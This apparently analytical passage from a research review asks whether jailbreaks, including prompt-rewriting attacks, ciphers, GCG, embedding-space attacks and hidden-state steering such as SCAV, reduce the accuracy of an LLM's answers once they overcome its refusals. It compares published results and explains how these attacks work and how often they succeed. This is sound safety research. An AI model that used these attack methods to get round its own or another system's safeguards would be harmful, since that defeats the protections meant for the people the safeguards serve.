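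This is good evidence that a jailbreak can damage answers, but the cause may not apply to embedding-space attacks. Many of the 37 jailbreaks make the request hard to read, for instance by encoding it, removing its vowels or translating it into Zulu or Hmong, so the model has to decode the question before answering. Liu and colleagues describe a related problem with an attack that rewrites requests and sometimes changes their meaning, so that a question about stealing sensitive information becomes one about ordinary theft. An embedding-space attack leaves the wording unchanged, but it could still damage answers by giving the model vectors unlike any it was trained on. Mei and colleagues say that altering a model's hidden states can degrade its answers, but they ran only attacks that work through text.

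Their results still include a rough baseline, because they also sent the 100 requests to Mistral without any attack. The HarmBench classifier counted 15% of the responses as successes, and BabyBLUE's figure was also 15%. Under a version of the attack by Zou and colleagues, the figures were 57% and 31%. The attack seems to have damaged the answers, since BabyBLUE's stricter checks lowered the success rate only when the attack was used. But the requests that Mistral answers without an attack may also be the easier ones, in which case the attack merely drew out answers to questions the model was less able to answer well.

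Other results suggest that missing knowledge is a large part of the explanation. Mei and colleagues found that stricter grading removed a smaller share of successes for proprietary models such as GPT-4, which are generally more capable than the small open-weight models in the study. In a wider test, Yan and colleagues found that accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose with model size within the Qwen2.5 family, and that an early version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 67–70% of questions correctly in all three orderings. If missing knowledge is the main cause of bad answers, they should become less common as open-weight models improve, even if attacks stay the same. Most of the jailbreak results here come from models released in 2023 and 2024, several with only 7 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about what attacks could elicit from a current model.

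A baseline is hard to obtain for a proprietary model because outsiders can usually test only the finished product. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should report results from before and after they add safety measures. Its researchers had no access to the earlier versions of the four models they examined, so they used scores on the chemistry part of WMDP as a substitute.

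A researcher with an open-weight model can build the baseline by retraining a copy until it stops refusing, but the retraining may itself change what the copy gets right. Asking harmless questions avoids this problem, because the unmodified model already answers them and the researcher can compare its accuracy with and without the adversarial vectors. That comparison misses any damage that occurs only when the attack has to overcome a refusal. The model that Nikolić and colleagues trained to refuse mathematics questions covers that case, with its accuracy before the refusal training as the baseline.

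## The view that the loss depends on the attack, the model and the task

A third view is that the loss of accuracy depends on the attack, the model and the kind of question. Some attacks leave a model's accuracy almost unchanged, while others destroy most of it. On this view, it isn't safe to generalise as the first two views do, whether by treating a forced answer as evidence of what the model knows or by suspecting that many forced answers are empty or wrong. You can't tell from the success rate how much accuracy an attack has removed, so you have to measure accuracy for the particular attack, model and kind of question.

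Two studies support this view, though they disagree about what the loss depends on. Nikolić and colleagues found that it varied enormously between attacks and was no smaller in larger models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that more capable models lose much less. (They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they tested, and are not the team behind *AdvPrefix*.)

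### Getting a model to refuse harmless questions

Nikolić and colleagues got models to refuse harmless questions in three ways, using biology questions from WMDP and mathematics problems.

The simplest way was a system prompt, an instruction that the model receives before the user's message. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 refused 99.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, when instructed not to answer mathematics questions. The versions with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters refused only 69.5% and 78.3%. The second way was fine-tuning, or further training, on questions paired with refusals, which produced the refusing model described earlier.

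The third way used a commercial model's existing refusals. GPT-4o rewrote GSM8K problems to mention weapons or crime, for instance bombs instead of apples, but kept the numbers and answers the same. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the resulting set, called EvilMath. Because rewriting a problem might make it harder, the researchers also made UnicornMath, in which the same problems are about mystical creatures or magical potions. Both sets are strange, but only EvilMath should trigger refusals, so a difference in accuracy between them suggests an effect of the attack.

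In one UnicornMath problem, a worker is paid in cargo and gets several raises, and the model has to compare the total with a second worker's. The model correctly found a difference of 20 kilograms after 20 shipments. It refused the EvilMath version. Under a jailbreak it wrote out a detailed solution, which counts as a successful attack by the usual standard of compliance, but it applied some of the raises to the wrong shipments and arrived at 7 kilograms.

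The researchers found no sign that teaching a model to refuse a subject also made it worse at that subject. If it had, no attack could have restored the model's accuracy. When they added a second instruction telling the model to answer after all, its accuracy returned to the original level on both biology and mathematics. Refusal training did not noticeably affect accuracy on other subjects either. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 83.6% on humanities and social science questions before learning to refuse mathematics, and 84.6% after.

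### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić and colleagues call the loss the jailbreak tax and define it as

$$\text{JTax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

BaseUtil is the share of questions that the original model answers correctly, with no refusal training and no attack. JailUtil is the share of the refusing model's answers under attack that are correct. A tax of 0 means the attack doesn't reduce accuracy, and a tax of 1, or 100%, means every answer is wrong.

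The original 70-billion-parameter Llama solved 93.9% of the GSM8K problems. The most damaging attack had a tax of 91%, so the attacked model solved 93.9% × (1 − 0.91), or about 8.5%, of the problems it did not refuse.

JailUtil leaves out refusals. Suppose an attack on 1,000 problems gets 400 answers, of which 300 are correct. The success rate is 40% and JailUtil is 75%, which gives a tax of 20%. The attacker gets correct answers to only 30% of the problems, mostly because the model refused 600 of them.

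(In one passage the researchers describe success as a correct answer in the required format, which would make JailUtil 100% by definition. Their formula counts any reply other than a refusal, and only that version makes sense of the results.)

The definition is less reliable when an attack often fails, because BaseUtil covers all the questions while JailUtil covers only those the attacked model answered, which may be easier or harder than the rest. If the original model would have solved 99% of the 400 problems in the example, the real loss from the attack is 24%. This matters for some published figures, since many-shot prompting, described below, got answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions in one test. It should matter less for embedding-space attacks, which reportedly get answers to nearly every request.

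Taxes measured on different kinds of test are also hard to compare. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions still gets 25% right. The same Llama had a baseline of 79.2% on WMDP, so guessing there would count as a tax of 68%. On GSM8K, where the answer is a number, guesses are almost never right, so the tax can approach 100%.

### Eight attacks with very different costs

Nikolić and colleagues applied eight attacks across five benchmarks. The counter-instruction in the system prompt caused no loss of accuracy. Fine-tuning the model to answer again caused little loss, as did many-shot prompting, which fills the prompt with examples of an assistant answering the forbidden kind of question.

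The largest losses came from attacks in which a second language model rewrites the request. In PAIR, GPT-4o-mini rewrites the prompt repeatedly, using tactics such as role play and emotional appeals, until a judge decides that the target model has complied. PAIR produced the 91% tax on GSM8K. TAP, which adds a branching search to the same idea, also had a very large tax, even though the researchers had told its rewriting model to keep the core information in the question. Like the affirmative target of an embedding-space attack, PAIR's judge selects for compliance, regardless of whether a rewrite leads to the right answer.

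Nikolić and colleagues gave the maximum loss as 97% in an earlier abstract, 92% in the abstract of the peer-reviewed paper, and 91% in that paper's results section. These differences don't affect the contrast with the attacks that cause almost no loss.

An attack's success rate was a poor predictor of how much it reduced accuracy. On the biology questions, fine-tuning and PAIR succeeded about equally often but reduced accuracy by very different amounts. The largest Llama model was a partial exception, because the attacks that succeeded most often on WMDP tended slightly to reduce its accuracy the most. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that the jailbreaks best at overcoming refusals tended to lower accuracy the most. The results probably differ because the two groups chose different attacks.

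Model size also made little difference to the tax, which was similarly high for most attacks on the Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Harder problems didn't bring a higher tax either. The researchers compared GSM8K with competition problems at three levels of difficulty, on which the 70-billion-parameter model's baseline accuracy fell from 90.1% to 44.5%. At the hardest level, PAIR removed more than 80% of the original accuracy, and TAP and an attack that translates the request each removed more than 40%. But the tax for both PAIR and TAP was highest on GSM8K.

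The EvilMath results show that the jailbreak tax also appears when the refusals come from a developer's own safety training. PAIR and TAP got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, and accuracy fell by up to 26%. The 26% figure is less reliable than the others. The researchers say they kept an EvilMath problem only if the model solved its UnicornMath counterpart, but they report a UnicornMath baseline of 56.5%, which is hard to reconcile with that filter. If they did select problems the model had solved once, accuracy would probably drop on a second attempt even without an attack, because a model doesn't solve every such problem reliably.

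*Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* proposes an attack that adjusts the model's next-token probabilities and leaves the prompt unchanged. It reports almost no loss of accuracy on mathematics, which suggests that getting past a refusal need not make a model less accurate.

### Smaller losses in more capable models

Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Nineteen use ciphers, which encode the request in, for example, Morse code or emoji so that safety filters don't recognise it. The others include role play, fake instructions and optimised strings. Most of the 28 came from people Anthropic pays or works with to attack its safeguards, whereas earlier studies relied mainly on academic attacks.

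All the questions were multiple choice and covered biology, except in one benchmark that covered graduate-level science more broadly. The researchers combined each jailbreak with ten ways of prompting the model, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or telling it to decode the request first. They kept the most accurate prompting method for each jailbreak and benchmark, and did the same for the baseline without a jailbreak.

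The table gives accuracy without a jailbreak and the average over all 28 jailbreaks, for three of the five benchmarks. GPQA Diamond contains the graduate-level science questions, and CloningScenarios asks about multi-step laboratory work with DNA. The last column is the relative loss averaged over all five, which corresponds to the jailbreak tax. (The figures for Sonnet 4.5 and for Opus 4.6 without extended thinking are calculated from the published accuracies.)

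| Model | WMDP biology | GPQA Diamond | CloningScenarios | Mean relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 82.2% → 55.1% | 64.6% → 39.1% | 57.6% → 39.7% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% → 77.8% | 74.2% → 56.6% | 66.7% → 48.4% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 88.7% → 83.5% | 85.9% → 70.9% | 75.8% → 62.7% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 89.9% → 87.8% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 7.7% |

The last two rows describe the same model. With maximum thinking, Opus 4.6 writes out much more reasoning before it answers, and this alone reduced the average loss by about a third. So the loss can vary even when the weights and the collection of attacks stay the same.

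The trend is steeper after correcting for guessing. On WMDP, where guessing would give 25% accuracy, Haiku 4.5 lost 33% of its total accuracy and 47% of its accuracy above that 25%. Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 2% and 3%, respectively.

Most of the 7.7% comes from CloningScenarios. On the other four benchmarks, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost only 3.5% on average. The relative measure can also mislead on CloningScenarios. Maximum thinking raised the model's accuracy under jailbreaks, which is what an attacker would care about, from 62.7% to 73.2%, but it raised the baseline even more, so the tax rose from 17% to 25%. The baseline scores on this benchmark are all multiples of 1/33, so it probably has only 33 questions, and one answer would move the score by three percentage points.

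The most capable configuration lost only about 2% of its accuracy when attacked with an optimised prefix that the researchers consider the strongest current attack on deployed safeguards.

### Recall, reasoning and longer tasks

Jailbreaks also reduced accuracy more on the benchmark that requires more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each benchmark requires by comparing the models' accuracy when they answered immediately with their accuracy under the best prompt that let them reason. The difference was about 1 percentage point on WMDP, so its questions mostly test recall, and about 25 points on GPQA Diamond. Averaged over all models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 12.0% on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

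For the three most capable models, benchmarks that involved more reasoning tended to show larger losses, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match). Haiku 4.5 showed no clear pattern. It lost about a third of its accuracy on every benchmark, apparently because it often failed to decode the question and so couldn't reason about it. The researchers call the pattern only suggestive because five benchmarks are too few to establish it and the benchmarks also differ in subject and length.

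They suggest a possible explanation but did not test it. A complicated jailbreak may use capacity that the model needs for reasoning, and a small mistake in an early step can then spoil the later ones. Such mistakes have less chance to build up when a question needs only one remembered fact. If this is right, the same attack on the same model could produce an accurate answer when the question asks for a fact and a wrong one when it asks for a long procedure.

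A preliminary test with longer tasks fits this explanation. The researchers gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals. The model worked as an agent that could search the web, use other tools and hand parts of the work to copies of itself. Its average score without a jailbreak was 58.6%. Under nine jailbreaks, five of them ciphers, the score fell by an average of 40.0%, to about 35%. The researchers reported a loss of 8–15% for the same model on single questions.

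The loss varied widely between jailbreaks. It was 1.7% for a simple letter-substitution cipher and 75.6% for a jailbreak that imitates a long series of classified dialogues. The researchers also required the agent to keep using the cipher throughout a task, but it did so in only about 28% to 77% of its turns, depending on the cipher. The 40% loss therefore comes from an agent that followed the attack's instructions only part of the time. A better adaptation of the jailbreaks might preserve more of the agent's ability. Tests on AgentHarm, an earlier benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, had shown little loss, but Nikolić and colleagues point out that they covered only one jailbreak.

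### Why the studies disagree

The Llama models cover a narrower range of ability than their sizes suggest. On GSM8K, the version with 405 billion parameters scored 95.1% without an attack, barely above the 93.9% of the version with 70 billion. All three models are from 2024 and don't produce the long reasoning that helped Opus 4.6, so Nikolić and colleagues would have missed a benefit that appears mainly in newer models.

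The choice of attacks probably matters more. More capable models are better at decoding ciphers. When Zhu and colleagues examined replies to GPQA Diamond questions, the models' success at decoding correlated strongly with their success on the questions (*r* = 0.79), and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Rewriting a request may do a different kind of damage, because if the rewriting model drops a number from a word problem, even a very capable target model can't recover it. All 28 jailbreaks in the newer study are fixed templates that need no language model to apply, so the study didn't test PAIR and TAP, the attacks with the highest tax in the older one.

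Ciphers explain only part of the trend. The loss from jailbreaks based on role play and fake instructions also fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, and it stayed below 10% in the stronger models.

Trying ten prompting strategies also reduces the measured loss. According to Zhu and colleagues, using any single strategy would have underestimated the remaining accuracy by several percentage points for most jailbreaks. The strategies probably strengthen the trend with capability too. Haiku 4.5 most often did best when it answered directly, while the most capable Opus models benefited from the instruction to decode first. Picking the best strategy is a reasonable model of an attacker who tries several approaches, but the researchers used the answer key to pick it, whereas an attacker would have to test the strategies on other questions with known answers.

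The designs differ most in what the attack has to overcome. Nikolić and colleagues attacked models that refused the questions. Zhu and colleagues asked harmless questions and measured the accuracy lost to the jailbreak separately from its ability to get past a refusal or a filter. Most of their jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current filters. Their low figures therefore show that a capable model can still answer accurately despite the text a jailbreak adds to a question, and Zhu and colleagues assume that the same holds when the request is harmful. However, they counted accuracy over all the questions, so any refusal would have raised the measured loss, while Nikolić and colleagues' jailbreak tax excludes refusals.

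The findings on difficulty conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments make different comparisons. Even the easiest mathematics problems in the Llama experiments take several steps, so comparing them with competition problems tests whether harder reasoning suffers more than easier reasoning. The Claude experiments compare reasoning with recall. Reasoning could suffer more than recall even if harder reasoning tasks suffer no more than easier ones.

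### What GCG suggests about embedding-space attacks

Neither study tested a continuous attack, which optimises the input vectors themselves. Apart from fine-tuning, every attack in both studies reaches the model as ordinary tokens. The closest to a continuous attack is GCG, the text attack by Zou and colleagues, which adds an optimised string of tokens to the request. It uses the same loss as an embedding-space attack and also leaves the wording of the question unchanged.

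GCG caused comparatively little loss in both studies. On GSM8K, Nikolić and colleagues found that GCG got answers about as often as TAP, but that the two attacks differed vastly in loss of accuracy. TAP's loss was very large, so GCG's was presumably much smaller. Zhu and colleagues report a loss near zero for GCG in every Claude model they tested, including Haiku 4.5.

The result for Claude is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers took the strings from an existing collection, apparently without fitting them to the models they tested, and the models had no need to refuse the questions. Claude may have ignored the strings as meaningless text, in which case they would not have damaged its answers. The older result is more relevant because in those experiments GCG had to overcome a refusal and was optimised directly on the Llama models.

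GCG's small loss of accuracy counts against one explanation of bad forced answers, that an attack aimed only at the first few words must ruin what follows. GCG also targets only the first few words, and many of the answers it obtained were evidently still correct. The comparison also suggests that changing the question reduces accuracy most, and an embedding-space attack doesn't change it. Across the 28 jailbreaks, Zhu and colleagues found that those adding more tokens tended to reduce accuracy more (a rank correlation of 0.69). An embedding-space attack can work with very few extra vectors, which also suggests a smaller loss.

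But GCG's strings consist of real tokens, whose vectors the model was trained on. A model that handles odd strings of familiar tokens well may handle the optimised vectors of an embedding-space attack poorly, because these can be unlike any token's vector. Zhu and colleagues checked whether more unusual inputs caused greater losses and found no significant link, but they measured unusualness by perplexity. Perplexity is defined only for sequences of real tokens, so their finding can't be extended to optimised vectors.

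Embedding-space attacks are also stronger than GCG, because freely adjusting vectors can raise the target's probability much higher than swapping tokens can. GCG's low tax doesn't show whether this added strength distorts the rest of the answer, so it can't serve as an estimate of the tax for embedding-space attacks.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run, because the weights of Llama 3.1 are public and Nikolić and colleagues have released their benchmark. A researcher could fit one set of vectors to an opening that contains no answer, add them to the input of a model trained to refuse GSM8K problems, and compare its accuracy with the original model's 82.1% or 93.9%, depending on model size. Adding the same vectors to the input of the original model, which never refused, would show how much of the loss the vectors cause by themselves. Adding random vectors of the same size would show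 whether any large disturbance of the input does similar damage, or only one fitted to the target.

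## Whether stronger perturbations damage the text

To find out whether the extra strength of an embedding-space attack damages the rest of the reply, researchers have mostly checked whether the text stays readable, and much less often whether its facts are right.

"Stronger" can mean four different things. An attack may move the vectors further, use more of them, run for more optimisation steps, or act on a deeper layer of the network. The first three are hard to separate. Schwinn and colleagues use signed gradient descent, which moves every number in every free vector up or down by the same fixed amount α at each step. After *t* steps on *n* vectors of *d* numbers each, the total distance from the starting point is therefore at most

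$$\lVert e_{\text{adv}}^{(t)} - e_{\text{adv}}^{(0)} \rVert_2 \;\le\; \alpha\, t\, \sqrt{n\,d}$$

Ten times as many steps can move the input ten times as far, and 20 vectors can move it about 4.5 times as far as one. So when the text gets worse with more steps or more vectors, the cause may be the larger change to the input.

### More optimisation steps

Stopping an attack too early can leave part of the refusal in place. In the preprint of *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn and colleagues tested individual attacks at the first step where the model produced the target. In one configuration, only 68.5% of the replies at that step were free of refusal phrases. In the rest, the model had apparently agreed and then declined. The figure rose to 100% when the researchers counted a request as a success if any step worked.

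Optimising for too many steps also makes attacks less effective. When the researchers tested universal attacks on new requests, the vectors from the final step succeeded less often than those from earlier steps in every configuration. For two Llama models, some attacks did better on new requests when the researchers fitted them to 25% of the data instead of 50%. Fitting to less data normally makes generalisation worse, so the researchers think the improvement came from the smaller number of steps used with less data.

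The 100% success rates in the published paper can't show this kind of decline, because they are also cumulative. An attack counts as successful if it produces one harmful reply in 20 checks, so one that produced a readable answer early on and nonsense by the end would still count.

*Continuous Embedding Attacks via Clipped Inputs in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (2024) measured the decline directly on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. Its attack replaces the whole input with free vectors, so the model never receives a question, and the vectors must produce an opening that names the task. The researchers sorted the replies into random text, repetition, irrelevant text, refusals after the agreeable opening, and relevant continuations. They counted a reply as a success if it began with the target opening, contained no refusal phrase, and had no more than half of its later tokens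 repeated. The table gives the success rates for inputs that started as random vectors.

| Number of free vectors | After 100 steps | After 500 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 90% | 88% |
| 40 | 78% | 68% | 60% |
| 100 | 72% | 38% | 18% |

All the published percentages are consistent with a set of 60 targets, so the drop from 90% to 88% would be one reply and the drop from 72% to 18% would be 32. The researchers describe repetition as the typical failure after many steps, and report a similar pattern for Vicuna, another 7-billion-parameter model. There may be fewer good replies than the table shows, because fluent but irrelevant text could pass all three of their rules.

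### More vectors

The bottom row of the table also shows that the attack succeeded less often with more vectors. After 1,000 steps, an attack with one vector succeeded on 88% of targets and an attack with 100 on only 18%.

The effect was less consistent in attacks that left the question in the input. Schwinn and colleagues found that the success of universal attacks on Vicuna fell from 87.1% to 71.2% as they added vectors. But on Llama 2, individual attacks worked better with more vectors, and on the other models the number made little difference. Llama 2's refusals were also the hardest to overcome at the first attempt. Extra vectors may therefore help until the model stops refusing and do damage after that, though the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

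### Overfitting to the target

Schwinn and colleagues blamed overfitting to the target for the lower scores with more vectors on the Harry Potter questions, and it would explain these declines too. If the vectors already give the target opening a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and further steps can lower it to 0.01 by raising the probability to 0.99. This barely helps the attacker, because the model would usually have produced the opening anyway. But signed gradient descent doesn't take smaller steps as the loss approaches zero, so the vectors keep moving. Since the loss depends only on the opening, these steps can also make the model repeat itself afterward without raising the loss.

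More vectors make overfitting easier because they give the optimiser more numbers to adjust. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 100 vectors contain 409,600 numbers, all adjusted to produce a target that may be ten tokens long.

The researchers placed the free vectors beside the request and left the request's own vectors unchanged, because they feared that changing those would overfit the attack and degrade the text. They also noticed, in tests on two models hardened against attacks, that free vectors that started as copies of a single character often made the model repeat that character, so the vectors' effect evidently lasted beyond the opening of the reply.

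*Continuous Embedding Attacks via Clipped Inputs in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* provides better evidence for overfitting. It reports an experiment that kept every number in the vectors within a certain range of the average embedding. For inputs that mixed random vectors with real tokens, this limit raised the success rate after 1,000 steps from 62% to 83% with 40 vectors, and from 30% to 60% with 100. With only one vector, the tightest limit cut the success rate from 88% to 8%, presumably because the vector could not vary enough to produce the target, while the loosest limit raised it to 95%.

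However, the limit also kept the vectors closer to those of real tokens. So the improvement fits another explanation equally well, that a network computes badly on inputs unlike anything in its training, whatever the attacker was aiming for. One way to distinguish these explanations is to change the vectors without fitting them to any target.

### Larger changes without a target

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Poisoning*, tested increasingly strong perturbations on the chat version of Llama 2 with ten harmful requests. They left the wording of each request unchanged, picked one of the embedding's 4,096 dimensions, and added the same number to it for every token. They then moved the number away from zero in small steps, in both the positive and negative directions, and sorted the replies.

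The model refused as usual when the changes were small. With larger changes, it sometimes answered the request in full and sometimes only in part. It might leave out one element, or describe the consequences of an act when asked for the method.

Still larger changes made the model answer off topic. It read "torture" as "turtle", and it answered another request with a paragraph about the European Union. As the changes grew further, the model repeated a sentence with a few words changed, then word for word, and in the worst cases it repeated a string of characters with no structure. No optimiser had fitted these vectors to a target, so overfitting can't explain the damage. A large enough change damages the text on its own. In an optimised attack, overfitting probably causes the large change.

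Yuan and colleagues found the same three ranges at all ten positions they tried. Their description of the transition as linear and predictable applies only to the order of the ranges. Within the mixed range, full answers occurred in scattered clusters among partial and irrelevant ones, so a slightly larger or smaller perturbation could turn a full answer into a partial or irrelevant one.

The location of these clusters also varied widely. In a larger test on six models, the average size of a successful change was almost 400 times as large for Google's Gemma as for Llama 3.1. For Llama 2, it was about seven times as large when the model always chose the most probable next token as when it sampled at random. The number of altered tokens also mattered. When the researchers changed only the most suspicious word in a request, the replies hardly shifted over the original range of perturbation sizes,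 so they had to extend the range tenfold. A perturbation that is large for one model or request can therefore be negligible for another.

Schwinn and colleagues found a similar pattern among their optimised attacks on the model that had unlearned Harry Potter. The largest perturbations were associated with higher perplexity and fewer correct answers. The comparison didn't hold everything except perturbation size fixed, so it doesn't show that size alone was responsible.

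### What perplexity and toxicity miss

In their safety experiments, the same researchers found the opposite. Replies to harmful requests had lower perplexity under attack than without it in every model, and the difference was greatest for Mistral. A low value does rule out some kinds of garbled output. It doesn't rule out repetition, stock phrases or false statements, as the definition makes clear:

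$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

*N* is the number of tokens in the reply, and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model assigns to the *i*-th token given the tokens before it.

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia and a model replies "Sydney is the capital of Australia." If each token has a probability of 0.4, the perplexity is 1/0.4 = 2.5. The correct sentence, with "Canberra", could easily have the same score. If the model instead writes the false sentence four times, the three extra copies are very predictable, because repetition is easy to predict once it has begun. If each token in those copies has a probability of 0.98, the perplexity of the whole reply falls to about 1.3. Lower perplexity counts as better, so the repetition improves the false answer's score. Stock phrases such as "I'd be happy to help you with that!" would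 also score well because they are so common.

Damage to the text can raise or lower its perplexity, because random characters have high perplexity and repeated sentences have low perplexity. This may be why large perturbations raised perplexity in the Harry Potter tests while attacks lowered it in the safety tests.

The comparison in the safety tests has two further problems. Without an attack, a safety-trained model mostly refuses, so the researchers were often comparing the perplexity of an answer with that of a refusal. Harmless questions, which the model answers either way, would have been a better test of quality. The scale is also unclear. They selected sample replies with a perplexity below 0.5, although perplexity as normally defined can't be lower than 1. If they reported its logarithm, 0.5 would correspond to a perplexity of about 1.65, which would mean the text was very predictable.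 One of their three published samples, chosen for low perplexity and high toxicity, is a fluent reply about a different crime from the one in the request.

They measured toxicity with a small classifier that scores how offensive or threatening a text is. Scores rose significantly under attack for Llama 2 and Mistral, but not for Vicuna. For a universal attack on Llama 2, they divided the replies into five bands by the attack's loss and found considerably more toxic replies where the loss was lower. They conclude that the attack's objective is related to the harm it causes.

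This is some evidence that fitting the opening affects more than the opening. But the result is the number of toxic replies in each band, not their share, so the low-loss bands could contain more toxic replies simply because they contain more replies. Toxicity also doesn't measure quality, since an insult repeated twenty times would score high, while calm and accurate instructions for something dangerous might score low. According to the preprint, the classifier often missed subtle toxicity.

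The finding that lower loss went with more toxic replies is therefore consistent with the finding that the final steps of an attack were less successful than earlier ones. The two results use different measures, and the best vectors may come from a point where the loss is already low but the optimiser has not yet pushed them much further.

Research on activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's hidden states to strengthen or weaken a trait, gives another reason not to rely on fluency. *Steering at the Source* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and found that coherence broke down as steering became stronger, and that declines in knowledge or fluency did not predict when. The breakdown came earlier and was steeper when steering pushed the model towards an extreme persona than towards neutral behaviour. So a model could pass a standard test of knowledge or fluency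 at a steering strength that already makes its longer answers incoherent.

### The depth of the layer

An attack can also act deeper in the network, on the hidden states. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied one such attack, called SCAV, in *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*. They trained a simple classifier at each layer to distinguish the hidden states of harmful requests from those of harmless ones. The attack shifts the hidden state of a harmful request until the classifier labels it harmless.

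In the chat version of Llama 2, changing layer 10, 20 or 30 alone reduced refusals, but changing layer 0 did not. SCAV depends on its classifier, which became accurate (above 95%) only from about the tenth layer. Attacks that fit free vectors to an affirmative target don't need a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, so the layer 0 result doesn't show that they are ineffective at the input.

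The network could also partly undo a change to a single layer. After Xu and colleagues shifted layer 10, the classifiers at later layers increasingly labelled the request as harmful again. This recovery did not occur when they shifted several neighbouring layers. A hidden-state attack may therefore have to alter several layers to have a lasting effect, which creates more opportunities to disturb the answer.

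It is still largely unknown whether deeper changes damage the text more or less. The comparison of single layers counts any reply without refusal phrases as a success, including garbled text, as Xu and colleagues themselves point out.

### Between refusal and breakdown

There seems to be a range of perturbation strengths that removes the refusal but leaves the text readable and relevant. The best evidence comes from SCAV, which computes the smallest change that satisfies the classifier at each layer it attacks, on the assumption that smaller changes damage the reply less.

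Besides checking for refusals, Xu and colleagues had a judge decide whether each reply was useful and, separately, whether it had language flaws, meaning repetition, inconsistency or vague paragraphs. They compared SCAV with the embedding-space attack from *Soft Prompt Threats* and with RepE and JRE, two older hidden-state methods that derive their direction from overall differences between harmful and harmless requests. The table gives GPT-4's ratings of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2's replies to two sets of 50 requests.

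| Attack | No refusal phrase | Useful | Language flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding-space attack | 56% / 64% | 40% / 38% | 62% / 66% |
| JRE | 80% / 90% | 68% / 70% | 70% / 70% |
| RepE | 70% / 94% | 86% / 92% | 44% / 24% |
| SCAV | 100% / 100% | 92% / 96% | 2% / 10% |

Human raters largely agreed with GPT-4 about SCAV, judging 92% and 90% of its replies to the two prompt sets useful. However, they found flaws in 12% of the replies to the first set, while GPT-4 found them in only 2%. SCAV chooses the layers and perturbation sizes automatically. Compared with choosing them by hand, this reduced language flaws by up to 20 percentage points and raised usefulness by 2 to 10 points, which suggests that much of the damage from a hidden-state attack is avoidable.

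The width of the range varies by model. Across seven open-weight models, an average of 84% of SCAV's replies were useful on one set and 90% on the other, and about one in eight had language flaws. For a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5, only 66% and 78% were useful.

The poor result for the embedding-space attack is harder to interpret. The developers of a competing method ran the attack, whereas Schwinn and colleagues reported 100% for the same model but took the best of 20 checks. Yuan and colleagues, who were also promoting a competing method, got a result in between. When they judged complete replies with a series of three classifiers, the attack's success rate on Llama 2 fell from nearly 100% to 74%. Its average over six models was 57%. All three groups worked with small models, so we can infer little from these numbers about how wide the range is in a current model.

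Yuan and colleagues' own attack reached a 96% success rate on 150 requests, but this is weak evidence that the text stayed intact. Their program tried about 42 perturbations per request on average and stopped as soon as the classifiers accepted a reply, so it had many chances to find one that they wrongly accepted. Without random sampling, the rate was 78%. The paper states that performance on harmless tasks is unaffected, but the attack is designed to alter the vectors only when a request is harmful, so this doesn't show how well the model answers while under attack.

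Recent work on steering finds similar limits in newer models. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on the 313 StrongREJECT requests. At the lowest reported steering strength, every reply was coherent but only one was also harmful. At three times that strength, 63 replies (20%) were still coherent, and at five times, only 4 were. Replies that were both harmful and coherent were therefore rare at both ends of the range. The researchers caution that their results don't establish a universal best strength or a sharp transition.

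*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses the same trade-off mathematically and notes that people currently choose the strength by trial and error. They don't always choose well. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered replies averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 when the researchers asked for the same behaviour in the prompt. The steered replies often strayed from the question, and steering did worst on tasks that depended on knowledge.

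The damage depends on how the perturbation is applied as well as its strength. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that uniform steering on Qwen3.6-27B moved the hidden states further from their normal values as its strength increased, and made the text less coherent. Two more targeted methods moved the hidden states much less.

Few of these experiments measured correctness. SCAV judged whether replies were "useful" but did not check their facts. *Angular Steering* (2025) comes closer to measuring correctness. Its method rotates hidden states instead of adding to them, which leaves their length unchanged. The researchers rotated them through a full circle in 10-degree steps and ran short benchmarks with known answers at each angle. Accuracy mostly did not fall, and in many cases it was higher than without steering, but smaller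 models lost accuracy on every benchmark at some angles. On school mathematics, the score also depended heavily on the format of the reply, so a model could lose marks even when it had worked out the right answer.

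## Whether correct facts survive the attack

Several studies have asked models questions with fixed answers under embedding-space attack. Nearly all of these studies used models that had gone through unlearning, to see whether the removed knowledge was still there. The results also bear on accuracy, because a correct answer shows that the model could retrieve that fact under attack, though not how many other facts the attack prevented it from retrieving.

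### The Harry Potter questions

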